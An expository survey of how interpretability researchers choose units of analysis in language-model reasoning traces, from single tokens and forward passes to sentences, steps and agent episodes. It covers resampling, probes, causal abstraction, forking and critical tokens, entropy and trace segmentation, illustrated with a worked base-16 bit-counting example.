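# Choosing the unit of analysis when interpreting language model computation

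## What is there to divide when a language model reasons or acts?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes its reply to a question one small piece at a time, and many current models first write out pages of working. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network gets from the question to the reply. To do this, they have to choose a unit of analysis, which could be a single piece of text, a sentence, a longer stretch of the working, or everything the model did on a task. This choice determines what they can measure, as well as what a safety monitor can notice and how soon.

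### How a model produces text

The smallest piece is the token: a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write one token, the network runs once on all the text so far, and this run is a forward pass. It ends in a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software around the network draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. If $x$ is the question and $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per forward pass:

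$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $z_{<t}$ stands for everything the model wrote before position $t$. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgement, treats the model's reasoning and its answer as two parts of one sequence, both produced by the same procedure.

During a forward pass, the network works through a stack of layers, computing a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones through attention, which weighs the earlier positions and mixes in information from them. In the standard design, the text so far determines all the activations. The software stores them to save work, but the network would compute the same ones again from the same text. A researcher can therefore stop a model at any point, change the text or leave it alone, and let the model continue.

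Much interpretability work explains a single forward pass. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) consider this too fine-grained for models that use their own output as input. An idea introduced at token 300 can affect token 3,000 through the text the model wrote in between, and no single pass contains that history as a sequence of events.

### Traces, agents and episodes

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes before its answer. A reasoning step is a stretch of the trace that a researcher treats as one unit. The mechanism described above does not mark where steps end, so every study needs to state a rule, such as starting a new step at each blank line.

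An agent is a language model with software that lets it act by passing its commands to a search engine, a code interpreter or a file system and adding the results to the text the model reads. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) converted agent runs from 21 public benchmarks into a format in which each step consists of one model call, including its reasoning, message and commands, and the results of those commands. A complete run on one task is an episode, or trajectory. Their final sample held 27,803 episodes and 947,383 steps, an average of about 34 steps per episode.

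The software records the boundary of an agent step, because the model stops there and text it did not write comes in. Researchers can still place this boundary differently. When Zhao and colleagues labelled behaviour, they counted only the model's own output as the step and treated the returned results as context.

### One small problem at several sizes

Bogdan and colleagues use a problem that is easy to follow by hand: how many binary digits (bits) does the base-16 number 66666 have? One base-16 digit corresponds to four bits and the number has five digits, so 5 × 4 = 20 seems right. But 6 in four bits is 0110, and a number does not start with a zero. The first digit contributes three bits, the other four digits contribute four each, and the answer is 19. (In decimal the number is 419,430, which lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>.)

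An invented trace for this problem might run:

> The number 66666 has five base-16 digits. Each base-16 digit takes four bits. So the answer should be 5 × 4 = 20.
>
> Wait, the first 6 is 0110, and a leading zero does not count. That removes one bit. So the answer is 19.

| Unit | How many in this trace | A question that fits the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | About 75, if numbers split into single digits | Why does the final number begin with 1 and not 2? |
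| Sentence | 6 | Where would the answer go if the fourth sentence were different? |
| Reasoning step | 2, with a cut at the blank line | Which step contains the mistake? |
| Whole trace | 1 | Did the model get the right answer by a sound route? |

With a Python interpreter, a model could solve the same problem in an episode of two agent steps. In the first, it writes a line of reasoning and a command that counts the bits, and the interpreter returns 19. In the second, it reports the result.

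Real traces are much longer. Bogdan and colleagues examined traces on hard mathematics questions that averaged about 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, or 29 tokens per sentence. The model they studied has 48 layers, so an average trace produces about 200,000 lists of activations.

### Resampling, probes and monitors

A model that draws its tokens at random rarely writes the same trace twice. One continuation from a given point is a rollout, and resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same point to see how they end. Suppose a researcher stops the invented trace after its third sentence and draws 100 rollouts, of which 50 end in 19 and 50 in 20. The researcher then keeps the fourth sentence and draws another 100, of which 90 end in 19 and 10 in 20.

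The usual measure of how far the answers have shifted is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $P$ without the sentence and $Q$ with it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. In the example this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The value is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they move apart. It depends on the order: with $P$ and $Q$ swapped it comes to 0.37. It also becomes infinite if an answer that occurs under $P$ never occurs under $Q$, which can easily happen with 100 rollouts, so the raw counts may need a small correction. Chance matters as well. With 100 rollouts, a true share of one half has a standard error of five percentage points, and small divergences can be noise.

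Unlike resampling, which needs only the text, probing requires access to the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them. For example, someone might collect activations from many traces and train a probe to predict, after each token, whether the trace will end in a correct answer. If the probe works, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, class probing among the methods that capture what information a system holds but not how the system transforms it.

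A monitor is a system, often another language model, that reviews a model's reasoning, actions or activations for trouble. It may look at each agent step as it happens or at the finished episode.

### The unit of measurement and the unit of verdict

Researchers can measure one unit and draw conclusions about another. Zhao and colleagues had a language model pick out up to three quotes of 3 to 15 words from each agent step and label each quote with one of 46 kinds of action. They used the labels to compute features of whole episodes, and from those features they inferred traits of models, for instance that Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Kimi-K3 are the most planful. They measured a few words at a time but drew conclusions about models, each seen over several hundred episodes on average. The two units are closer in size in one of Bogdan and colleagues' methods, which measures a change in the predictions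 at each token and averages these changes into a score for the sentence.

The invented trace shows why it helps to distinguish what a grader reads from what the verdict is about. A grader who marks the trace sentence by sentence will find one false sentence in six, the one that arrives at 20. From the same marks, the grader can conclude that the trace contains an error but does not end in one. The description "the study works at the level of sentences" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what the verdict is about.

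### What makes a unit good

A good unit of analysis has a single content, and intervening on it has a definite effect that doesn't depend on how the change is worded. The findings should also hold when the text is divided differently, and the analysis should be practical to run.

On the first of these, Bogdan and colleagues argue for using sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. This is only roughly true. In the trace above, a lone "6" has little content, but the fourth sentence contains three things: an expression of doubt ("Wait"), a fact about the digit 6, and a rule about leading zeros. An experiment that replaces the whole sentence cannot separate their effects.

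The same text can give different results depending on how it is divided. Suppose that deleting the fourth sentence has little effect because the fifth, "That removes one bit", is enough for the model to reach the same answer. Taken separately, neither sentence looks important. If the text is divided at the blank line instead, both sentences belong to one step, and deleting that step might change the answer. Sentence scores alone would then partly reflect where the full stops fall.

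Some combinations of unit and method require too much compute to be practical. Resampling 100 times at every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 rollouts. If a rollout is on average half as long as the trace, that means generating roughly 30 million tokens to study one trace. Resampling at every token would take nearly 900 million. A probe needs far less compute per reading because the forward passes have already produced the activations, so token-level probing is practical where token-level resampling mostly isn't.

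The requirement of a definite effect needs more explanation, and there is a formal theory that deals with it.

### When is a coarse description legitimate?

Describing a trace as six sentences, or a network as a short algorithm, replaces many small variables with a few large ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out when this is allowed. It compares two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules that determine their values. The low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, with individual activations as its variables. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is an algorithm a person can follow. An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, sets the rest aside, and translates each group's values into values of its high-level variable.

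The test is whether intervening and translating can trade places. One route is to fix some activations, run the network, and translate the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run that. The algorithm is a legitimate abstraction if both routes always lead to the same result:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

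In this equation $i$ is the intervention, $\tau$ translates states, $\omega$ translates interventions, and Solve gives the state in which a model settles.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons stand for the first check and four others for the second. On the input triangle–triangle, triangle–square, the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the output is False. Suppose we run the network on another input whose first pair is square–triangle, copy the values of the four first-pair neurons into the original run, and let that run finish. In the algorithm, the first check now fails like the second, so the output should become True, and in the network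 it does. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. When an algorithm describes a network only approximately, the share of swaps on which the two give the same output serves as a score for the description.

The relation fails when a coarse variable merges things that behave differently. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) states the idea loosely: variables belong together only if they "work the same way" under the interventions in question. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give an exact version, the abstract invariance condition, which rules out merging two low-level values if their later effects differ. In their example, one cheap insurance plan leads to approved claims with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the probability of approval after buying a cheap plan could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. At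 one of the two insurers in the example, four out of five customers with a cheap plan have the better one, and their overall approval rate is 0.74. At the other insurer, the rate for cheap-plan customers is 0.26.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how this happened in medicine. Researchers used diets to raise total cholesterol, and some found more heart disease while others found less. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful type and a protective type, and different diets raised different types.

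A variable can also be too fine-grained. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one. Saying that one particular token caused an answer can mislead in the same way if a dozen other tokens would have produced the same answer.

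A serious weakness of the theory is that its results depend on which translations are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They got perfect matching scores even from untrained language models with random weights. Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but assumes something about how networks store information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the result but reply that such a match gives control over the network in principle without explaining much. They want an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs as well.

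Experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that the causal approach is nonetheless the right one to build on. They took ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, made deliberately broken versions of those explanations, and tried more than thirty measures of validity. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they also tested the parts of the system left out of the explanation as irrelevant.

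### Does the wording of a step matter?

When researchers study text, they usually ignore the exact wording. "The sentence that points out the leading zero" is a coarse variable, and each way of phrasing the point is one of its low-level values. If different phrasings lead the model to different answers, the sentence has no single effect, just as a cheap plan has none.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, offer some evidence that wording does matter. They interrupted the traces of nine open-weight models, altered them in seven ways, and let the models continue. The alterations included random characters and false facts, and the models mostly recovered. The most consistent loss of accuracy came from a change that should have been harmless, in which another model rewrote the trace so far and kept its content. Seven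 of the nine models then wrote shorter traces, though the other two wrote much longer ones. The authors blame the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Sentences that express doubt normally made up about 15% of a trace, but only about 8% of what the models wrote after a paraphrase. The accuracy losses were small, and the rewriting covered everything up to the interruption, so this tells against treating long stretches as pure content more than it tells against single sentences.

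*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that rewording one reasoning step while leaving the others alone hardly ever affected whether the model could reach the right answer. Deleting the step hardly ever did either, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the chain. Because the steps had almost no effect to begin with, the rewording result doesn't meaningfully show that a step's effect is independent of its wording.

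One response is to keep the coarse unit and state exactly how the intervention is carried out. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how a high-level change is made in detail, for example which diets count as ways of raising cholesterol. For a reasoning trace, this means stating whether the replacement sentence comes from the same model, a different model or the researcher. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adds that intervening on an aggregate is ambiguous, because the intervention may set each component directly and cut it off from its usual causes, or it may only enforce the total. Similarly, a researcher can paste in a sentence with the desired meaning or resample until the model writes one. Resampling keeps the wording within what the model would normally produce but requires many more rollouts, and the two methods may give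 different results.

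## What does studying single tokens show?

Replacing a token takes almost no decisions, because the forward pass that produced it also gave a probability to every alternative. A researcher can substitute one of the likelier alternatives, let the model continue and see what it generates. To replace a whole sentence, the researcher has to decide who writes the new one and how to word it.

### Where answers fork

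Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens: single tokens whose replacement by a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. They first had the model answer a question once, taking the most probable token each time. At every position of this base path they put in each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and drew 30 rollouts from each. A second language model picked out the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution just before the model chooses is a weighted average:

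$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x, z_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

A sudden jump in $o_t$ along the base path means that the token written there changed which answers the rollouts reach. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common among the rollouts until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. From then on, the rollouts ended in Mia Sara. The model made another false statement later, but the answer was already fixed. Other jumps occurred at tokens with little meaning of their own. In one arithmetic problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

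The study tested GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Using a statistical test for jumps, the team found at least one in 63% of traces on a letter puzzle, 43% on a broad multiple-choice exam, 27% on grade-school maths and none on a coin-flip task. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance of reaching the end of the base path without drawing an alternative token that shifts the answers a lot. Task averages ranged from 13% to 33%. Small risks add up, so a 1% chance of drawing such an alternative at each token leaves a survival rate of 20% after 160 tokens.

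With 30 rollouts, a share near one half has a standard error of nine percentage points, so a jagged curve may only reflect sampling. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Forking Fast* on two small models, drawing 200 rollouts per position on 100 questions and 1,000 per position on two of those questions. The curves became smoother as the rollouts increased, and the error shrank almost exactly as expected from random sampling (a fitted exponent of −0.49, against −0.5). The smoother curves had long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp steps between them. The 2024 paper called GPT-3.5's behaviour "considerably more chaotic" than its confident answers suggest. Some of that was probably sampling noise, but the forks are real.

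### Critical tokens

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, took 100 incorrect traces from each of two sets of maths problems and drew 64 rollouts after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the trace. In one trace, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made the model much more likely to get the right answer.

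They found such a token in 199 of the 200 traces. This is weak evidence, since a wrong trace has to reach a success rate of zero somewhere. Comparing the critical tokens with the errors that human annotators had marked was more informative. The critical token differed from the marked error in 65% of the easier problems and 87% of the harder ones. On the harder set, it came before the marked error in 56 traces and after it in 31. So a model can already be unlikely to reach the right answer before it writes anything false, and it can still have a chance after writing something false, as in the invented trace that reaches 20 and then corrects itself.

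When Lin and colleagues blocked the critical token and made the model choose another, a single attempt succeeded about 30% of the time. At least one of 64 attempts succeeded in over 90% of traces, but the definition of a critical token nearly guarantees this, because if no rollout from the previous token had succeeded, that token would have been the critical one.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the idea to traces that reach the correct answer. It replaces a token with each likely alternative, generates one continuation from each, and marks the token as critical if every continuation ends in a wrong answer. This takes far less compute, but one continuation isn't enough to tell whether the alternative token caused the wrong answer or the continuation went wrong by chance.

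### Is an uncertain token a decision?

Entropy is a tempting substitute for rollouts because the forward pass already supplies it. For next-token probabilities $p_{t,j}$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \ln p_{t,j}$$

which is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition maths. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The uncertain ones were often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the near-certain ones completed words, code or formulas.

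They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Lowering it at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens. When they trained models by rewarding correct answers, updating on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy matched updating on all tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.7 and 11 points higher on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition.

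This is good evidence that uncertain tokens matter as a group. Whether a given uncertain token is a fork is a separate question, and the weighted average above gives half of the answer. Suppose the model writes $w$ with probability $p$, and $\bar{o}$ is the average answer distribution over the alternatives. Then

$$o_{t,w} - o_t = (1-p)\,(o_{t,w} - \bar{o})$$

so a token with a probability of 99% can't move any answer's share by more than one percentage point. Forks therefore need uncertainty. But if the alternatives lead to the same answers, the right-hand side is zero however uncertain the model is. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as an example, and it uses rollouts to weed out such cases.

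Studies that pick forking tokens by uncertainty also disagree about what kinds of tokens these are. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) again found mainly transition words. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), whose method branches where a model's confidence is low, found that the most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators, and that 83% of the forks fell inside or right after a key step.

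*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents the most direct challenge. It shortened reasoning traces by keeping only the highest- or lowest-entropy sentences, then had six models answer from what was left. Neither rule reliably beat keeping sentences at random. Keeping low-entropy single tokens did seem to help on maths, but this was because digits tend to have low entropy. Few tokens are possible where the context calls for a number. The advantage disappeared on science questions.

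Entropy may still be useful for judging whole traces. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, the shape of the uncertainty curve over a trace predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that changing a model's activations steered it more easily at tokens where it was more uncertain.

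### Inside one forward pass

Resampling shows that "Mia" changed the answer, but it doesn't show why the network wrote "Mia". *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to study this using attribution graphs, which trace the prediction of one token back through the network. In each layer, a component called a multi-layer perceptron processes what attention has gathered at each position. The researchers replace the perceptrons with a transcoder, which is trained to approximate them using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. They run the text through this replacement model and hold the attention pattern fixed, so that the features influence one another additively.

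The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the weight of an edge is the activation of the source times its linear effect on the target, $a_s \, w_{s \to t}$. A feature with an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the target's score. A researcher can then start at the predicted token and follow the largest contributions backwards.

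*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examined a predicted "Wait". The adapters are features that capture what reasoning training changed in a model. The prediction depended mainly on features that promote "Wait" directly and on others that respond to the prompt's formatting. Earlier backtracking words in the text also contributed, which fits language models' general tendency to repeat patterns. None of this looks like mistake detection, but the graphs leave out the original model's own computation, which could contain a mistake detector.

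Attribution graphs have other limits. They hold attention fixed, so they can't explain why the network attended to one position and ignored another. The replacement model is an approximation, and people usually have to label the features by hand, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce that work. Each graph also takes the text so far as given. In the invented trace, a graph for the "1" in the final "19" might lead back to "That removes one bit", but explaining why the model wrote that sentence would require examining seven or so other forward passes. Some researchers build larger graphs to get around this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each reasoning step, and the unfaithfulness study merges the graphs of selected tokens into one per sentence.

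### Words that go with right and wrong answers

Discourse tokens are words that organise an argument, such as "Wait". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how probable these words are immediately after a blank line, where a new stretch of reasoning begins. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B), the probability of "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that ended correctly and 25.8% in traces that didn't. "Therefore" was more probable in correct traces (4.1%) than in incorrect ones (1.6%). In QwQ-32B, which has the same base model but different training, "Alternatively" averaged 7.8% in correct traces and 17.8% in incorrect ones. The tokens that distinguished correct from incorrect traces were similar across three sizes of the R1 model but varied with the training method. Even "The" was more probable in correct traces in R1-32B and in incorrect traces in QwQ-32B.

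It would be a mistake to conclude that "wait" does harm. Hard questions plausibly produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues tried preventing the models from writing these words, with the following average accuracies over three benchmarks:

| Model | No words blocked | Words linked to right answers blocked | Words linked to wrong answers blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
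| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

In the first two models, blocking the words that accompany failure hurt performance more than blocking the others, which suggests that these words help the model recover. The third model, which learned to reason from only about 1,000 example traces, did slightly better without them. The authors describe their analyses as correlational. Blocking a whole class of words throughout a trace is an intervention, but it doesn't show what any particular "wait" does.

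They also cut traces off at successive points and asked for an answer each time. The probability of the correct answer usually rose in one sudden jump. A "wait" before the jump tended to introduce a new attempt, while one after it tended to introduce a check of an answer already found. A "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in probability in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B. Counting "wait" tokens would not distinguish these uses.

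### One token, several operations

The activations at a token also depend on the kind of reasoning in the surrounding text. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found this in three models. They had GPT-5 divide maths and theorem traces into spans and label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. They then trained a probe to identify the operation from activations. On new spans from Qwen3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the position in the trace.

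Next the researchers took tokens that often occur in two different operations and compared each token's activations across the two. In early layers the two groups of activations were mixed. In the middle and later layers they separated by operation, and in the final layer they became more mixed again. When the researchers stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, it matched the span's operation less closely.

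The labels are imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 76% of 84 spans, and nobody validated where the spans begin and end. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from a list of important words. In the middle layers, the signal was also spread fairly evenly over a span, whereas in early layers it was mostly in a few cue words. A probe can detect the operation at a single token even though the operation belongs to the whole span.

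### Which tokens does the answer need?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, deleted tokens instead of replacing them. Their procedure tries removing each token of a reasoning trace in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to the remaining reasoning and the answer. It then deletes the token whose removal leaves that probability highest, and repeats the process on the shorter trace. On grade-school maths, the procedure kept equations and symbols longest and removed pronouns and other referring expressions early. Weaker models trained on these shortened traces did better than those trained on traces that other methods had cut to the same length, so the tokens it kept seem to carry useful content.

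Ranking tokens once, from the full trace, predicted later deletions worse than re-ranking them as the trace shrank, so a token's importance depends on which other tokens remain. A small network given only the amount of attention each token received from later ones predicted the effect of deleting that token, with a correlation of 0.88 on 1,000 new problems. In that sense models encode the importance of tokens, though, as with any probe, they may not use the information. All the traces were correct, and the authors consider the method practical only up to about 500 tokens.

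The symbols that survive in Singh and Hakkani-Tür's study are mostly different tokens from the uncertain connectives in Wang and colleagues' study. I see no conflict between these findings, because the model makes choices at the connectives and later text relies on the results.

The entropy study also reduced maths traces to their number tokens and asked the models to answer from those, but the models did poorly when given only the text of the numbers. When the researchers also restored the activations those tokens had in the full trace, 10–20% of the tokens were enough to recover almost all of the accuracy on one competition set. The text was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from information the activations carried from the rest of the trace. Restoring activations at line breaks and full stops didn't help.

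### What it costs to look at every token

The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study has 4,208 tokens. Drawing 100 rollouts at each token takes about 421,000 rollouts, 29 times the 14,400 needed to draw 100 at each sentence. The forking-paths method also tests several alternatives at each position, which further multiplies the number of rollouts. Even on GPT-3.5's short answers, it used about a million tokens per base path.

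Nearly certain tokens can't be forks, so if they make up half of the tokens, as in Wang and colleagues' data, skipping them halves the number of rollouts. *Forking Fast* finds the jumps statistically and averages neighbouring positions between them. With 30 rollouts at every token, this smoothing was as accurate as using about seven times as many rollouts without it. In one example, 20 rollouts at every second token closely reproduced a curve based on 1,000 at every token. On the average trace above, that scheme would need about 42,000 rollouts. But smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks. It also reduces the number of rollouts needed to resample sentences, so resampling tokens still takes more.

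The extra rollouts show exactly where a fork occurs. In *Forking Fast*, the error around forks more than doubled when the spacing between resampled positions grew from 4 tokens to 16. At a spacing of 16, the analysis in effect missed the fork. Resampling by token shows that the answer changed at "Mia", while resampling by sentence would show only that it changed somewhere in the sentence that names Mia Sara. A researcher could resample every sentence first and then only the tokens in the five most influential sentences, for about 29,000 rollouts in total, but this would miss any sentence in which two forks cancel out.

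Rollouts from a token run to the final answer, so they include every effect the token has through later text, but they combine these effects into one number. If "Mia" leads to a false claim about a film and the claim leads to the answer, the jump at "Mia" doesn't show whether the claim was needed to reach the answer.

### The case for keeping the token

The best reason to keep working with tokens is that the model's architecture defines them. Researchers can reasonably divide the same trace into different sentences or steps, but they don't have to decide where a token ends. Each token has its own forward pass, activations and exact probability, and the alternatives to it are the other tokens the model assigned probabilities to. Sentence scores can't be broken down into token scores, but token measurements can be added up into scores for any larger unit, so they remain usable if a later study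 divides the text differently.

Tokens are not natural units of meaning, because developers fix the vocabulary before training and different models split text differently. One model may write "19" as a single token where another writes two, so a fork between "1" and "2" in the second model would be a fork between "19" and "20" in the first. To compare methods fairly, Singh and Hakkani-Tür had to count lengths with the tokenizer of the model they were training. They also had another language model sort the tokens into six categories, such as symbolic maths and grammatical filler, to find a pattern in their deletions.

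## How is a reasoning trace cut into steps, and what do the steps show?

Reasoning steps have no fixed boundaries, unlike tokens, whose boundaries are set by the model's vocabulary. A segmentation splits a trace $z$ into consecutive pieces $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ that reproduce the trace when joined in order. The invented trace about 66666 has six sentences, so even if cuts may fall only between sentences, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible segmentations. Researchers choose among them with rules based on punctuation, particular words, the network's probabilities or another model's analysis of the text.

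### Cutting at punctuation

The most common rule starts a new step at every blank line (two consecutive newline characters). *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to follow a model's reasoning step by step. It suits that purpose because a program can detect the end of a step as soon as the blank line arrives, without a second model.

The weakness of splitting at blank lines is that the steps depend on layout. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model put a blank line before and after each equation. The words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" became one step and the equation they introduce became the next. The first of these steps makes no claim that someone could judge on its own. The steps can also be very short. In most open models that reason at length, Xiong and colleagues counted more than 150 steps per trace,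 with only about 30 tokens in each. That is close to the 29 tokens per sentence in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, so a "paragraph" in a long trace may be little more than a sentence.

A sentence splitter cuts the trace after each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, except in decimals and abbreviations. It can make mistakes on formulas and code, which often have no full stops, and on numbered lists, where "1." looks like the end of a sentence. Even a correctly identified sentence may have two functions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", which draws a conclusion and then plans a check. The paper keeps most sentences whole but splits those whose clauses have different functions.

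### Cutting at transition words

Another rule starts a new step at each word that tends to open a new move in the reasoning, such as "wait", "so", "however" and "therefore". Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, then merge any piece shorter than 100 characters into the one after it, which keeps a brief "First … so …" from becoming two steps.

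This rule ignores layout but depends on the word list. A phrase like "so far" can trigger a false cut, and a new step that opens with an unlisted word stays attached to the previous one. Models also tend to use different words, so Banfi and colleagues made a separate list for each model, partly by reading traces and partly by having GPT-5 Mini extract keywords from a sample. They did not test the rule on coding tasks.

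Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, combine the two signals. They cut only where a blank line and a transition word occur together, as in a paragraph that opens with "Wait" or "Alternatively". This avoids a cut at a blank line before an equation, but it also misses paragraphs that change direction without one of the listed words.

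### Cutting by entropy or by similarity of meaning

An entropy-based rule starts a new step wherever the entropy of the next-token probabilities rises above a threshold, on the theory that a model is most uncertain when it is deciding what to do next. The rule needs no word list, but the threshold is hard to set. Cutting at the most uncertain fifth of tokens, the group that Wang, Yu and colleagues singled out, would divide an average trace of 4,208 tokens into about 840 pieces of about five tokens each. A higher threshold gives fewer pieces, but many cuts would fall inside a calculation if the uncertain tokens are mostly variables, digits and operators, as in *Fork-Think with Confidence*. The boundaries also depend on which model supplies the probabilities, and a researcher who has only the text can't reproduce them.

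Banfi and colleagues chose the word list after finding that sentence embeddings didn't give stable enough boundaries. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then place boundaries where the similarity drops. The team tried several versions of this, including clustering the sentences, merging similar neighbours, and searching for the division with the most similarity inside each piece. In pilot runs, the embeddings often reflected sentence length and recurring transition words more than the content of the reasoning.

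### Using a language model as the segmenter

A language model can divide a reasoning trace into steps if it is given a description of what a step is. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B three principles for doing this. A step should have a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one calculation. Its lines should follow a continuous train of thought. A new step must begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

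They also required the segmenter to copy the text exactly. A program can easily check this by joining the pieces and comparing the result with the original, character by character. The check matters because a language model that copies a long text may drop a line or correct a mistake, and mistakes are often what the researcher wants to study. But the check doesn't test where the cuts fall, so it would pass a segmentation that left the entire trace in one piece or cut it after every word.

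Copying also takes a lot of compute, because the segmenter has to write out the whole trace again. A researcher could instead number the sentences and ask only for the numbers where new steps begin, but then no step could begin mid-sentence.

Xiong and colleagues avoided repeating this work by training models to segment their own reasoning. They took 20,000 maths problems, generated 16 solutions to each with a small model, and kept up to four correct ones per problem. They had Llama-3.1-70B segment each solution eight times and discarded every attempt that didn't reproduce the original solution or follow the required format. They then trained the small model on the remaining examples, so that it wrote step markers as it reasoned.

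| Model | Steps with cuts at blank lines (original model) | Steps the trained model marked | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.0 | 44.2% and 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 6.8 | 73.3% and 73.3% |

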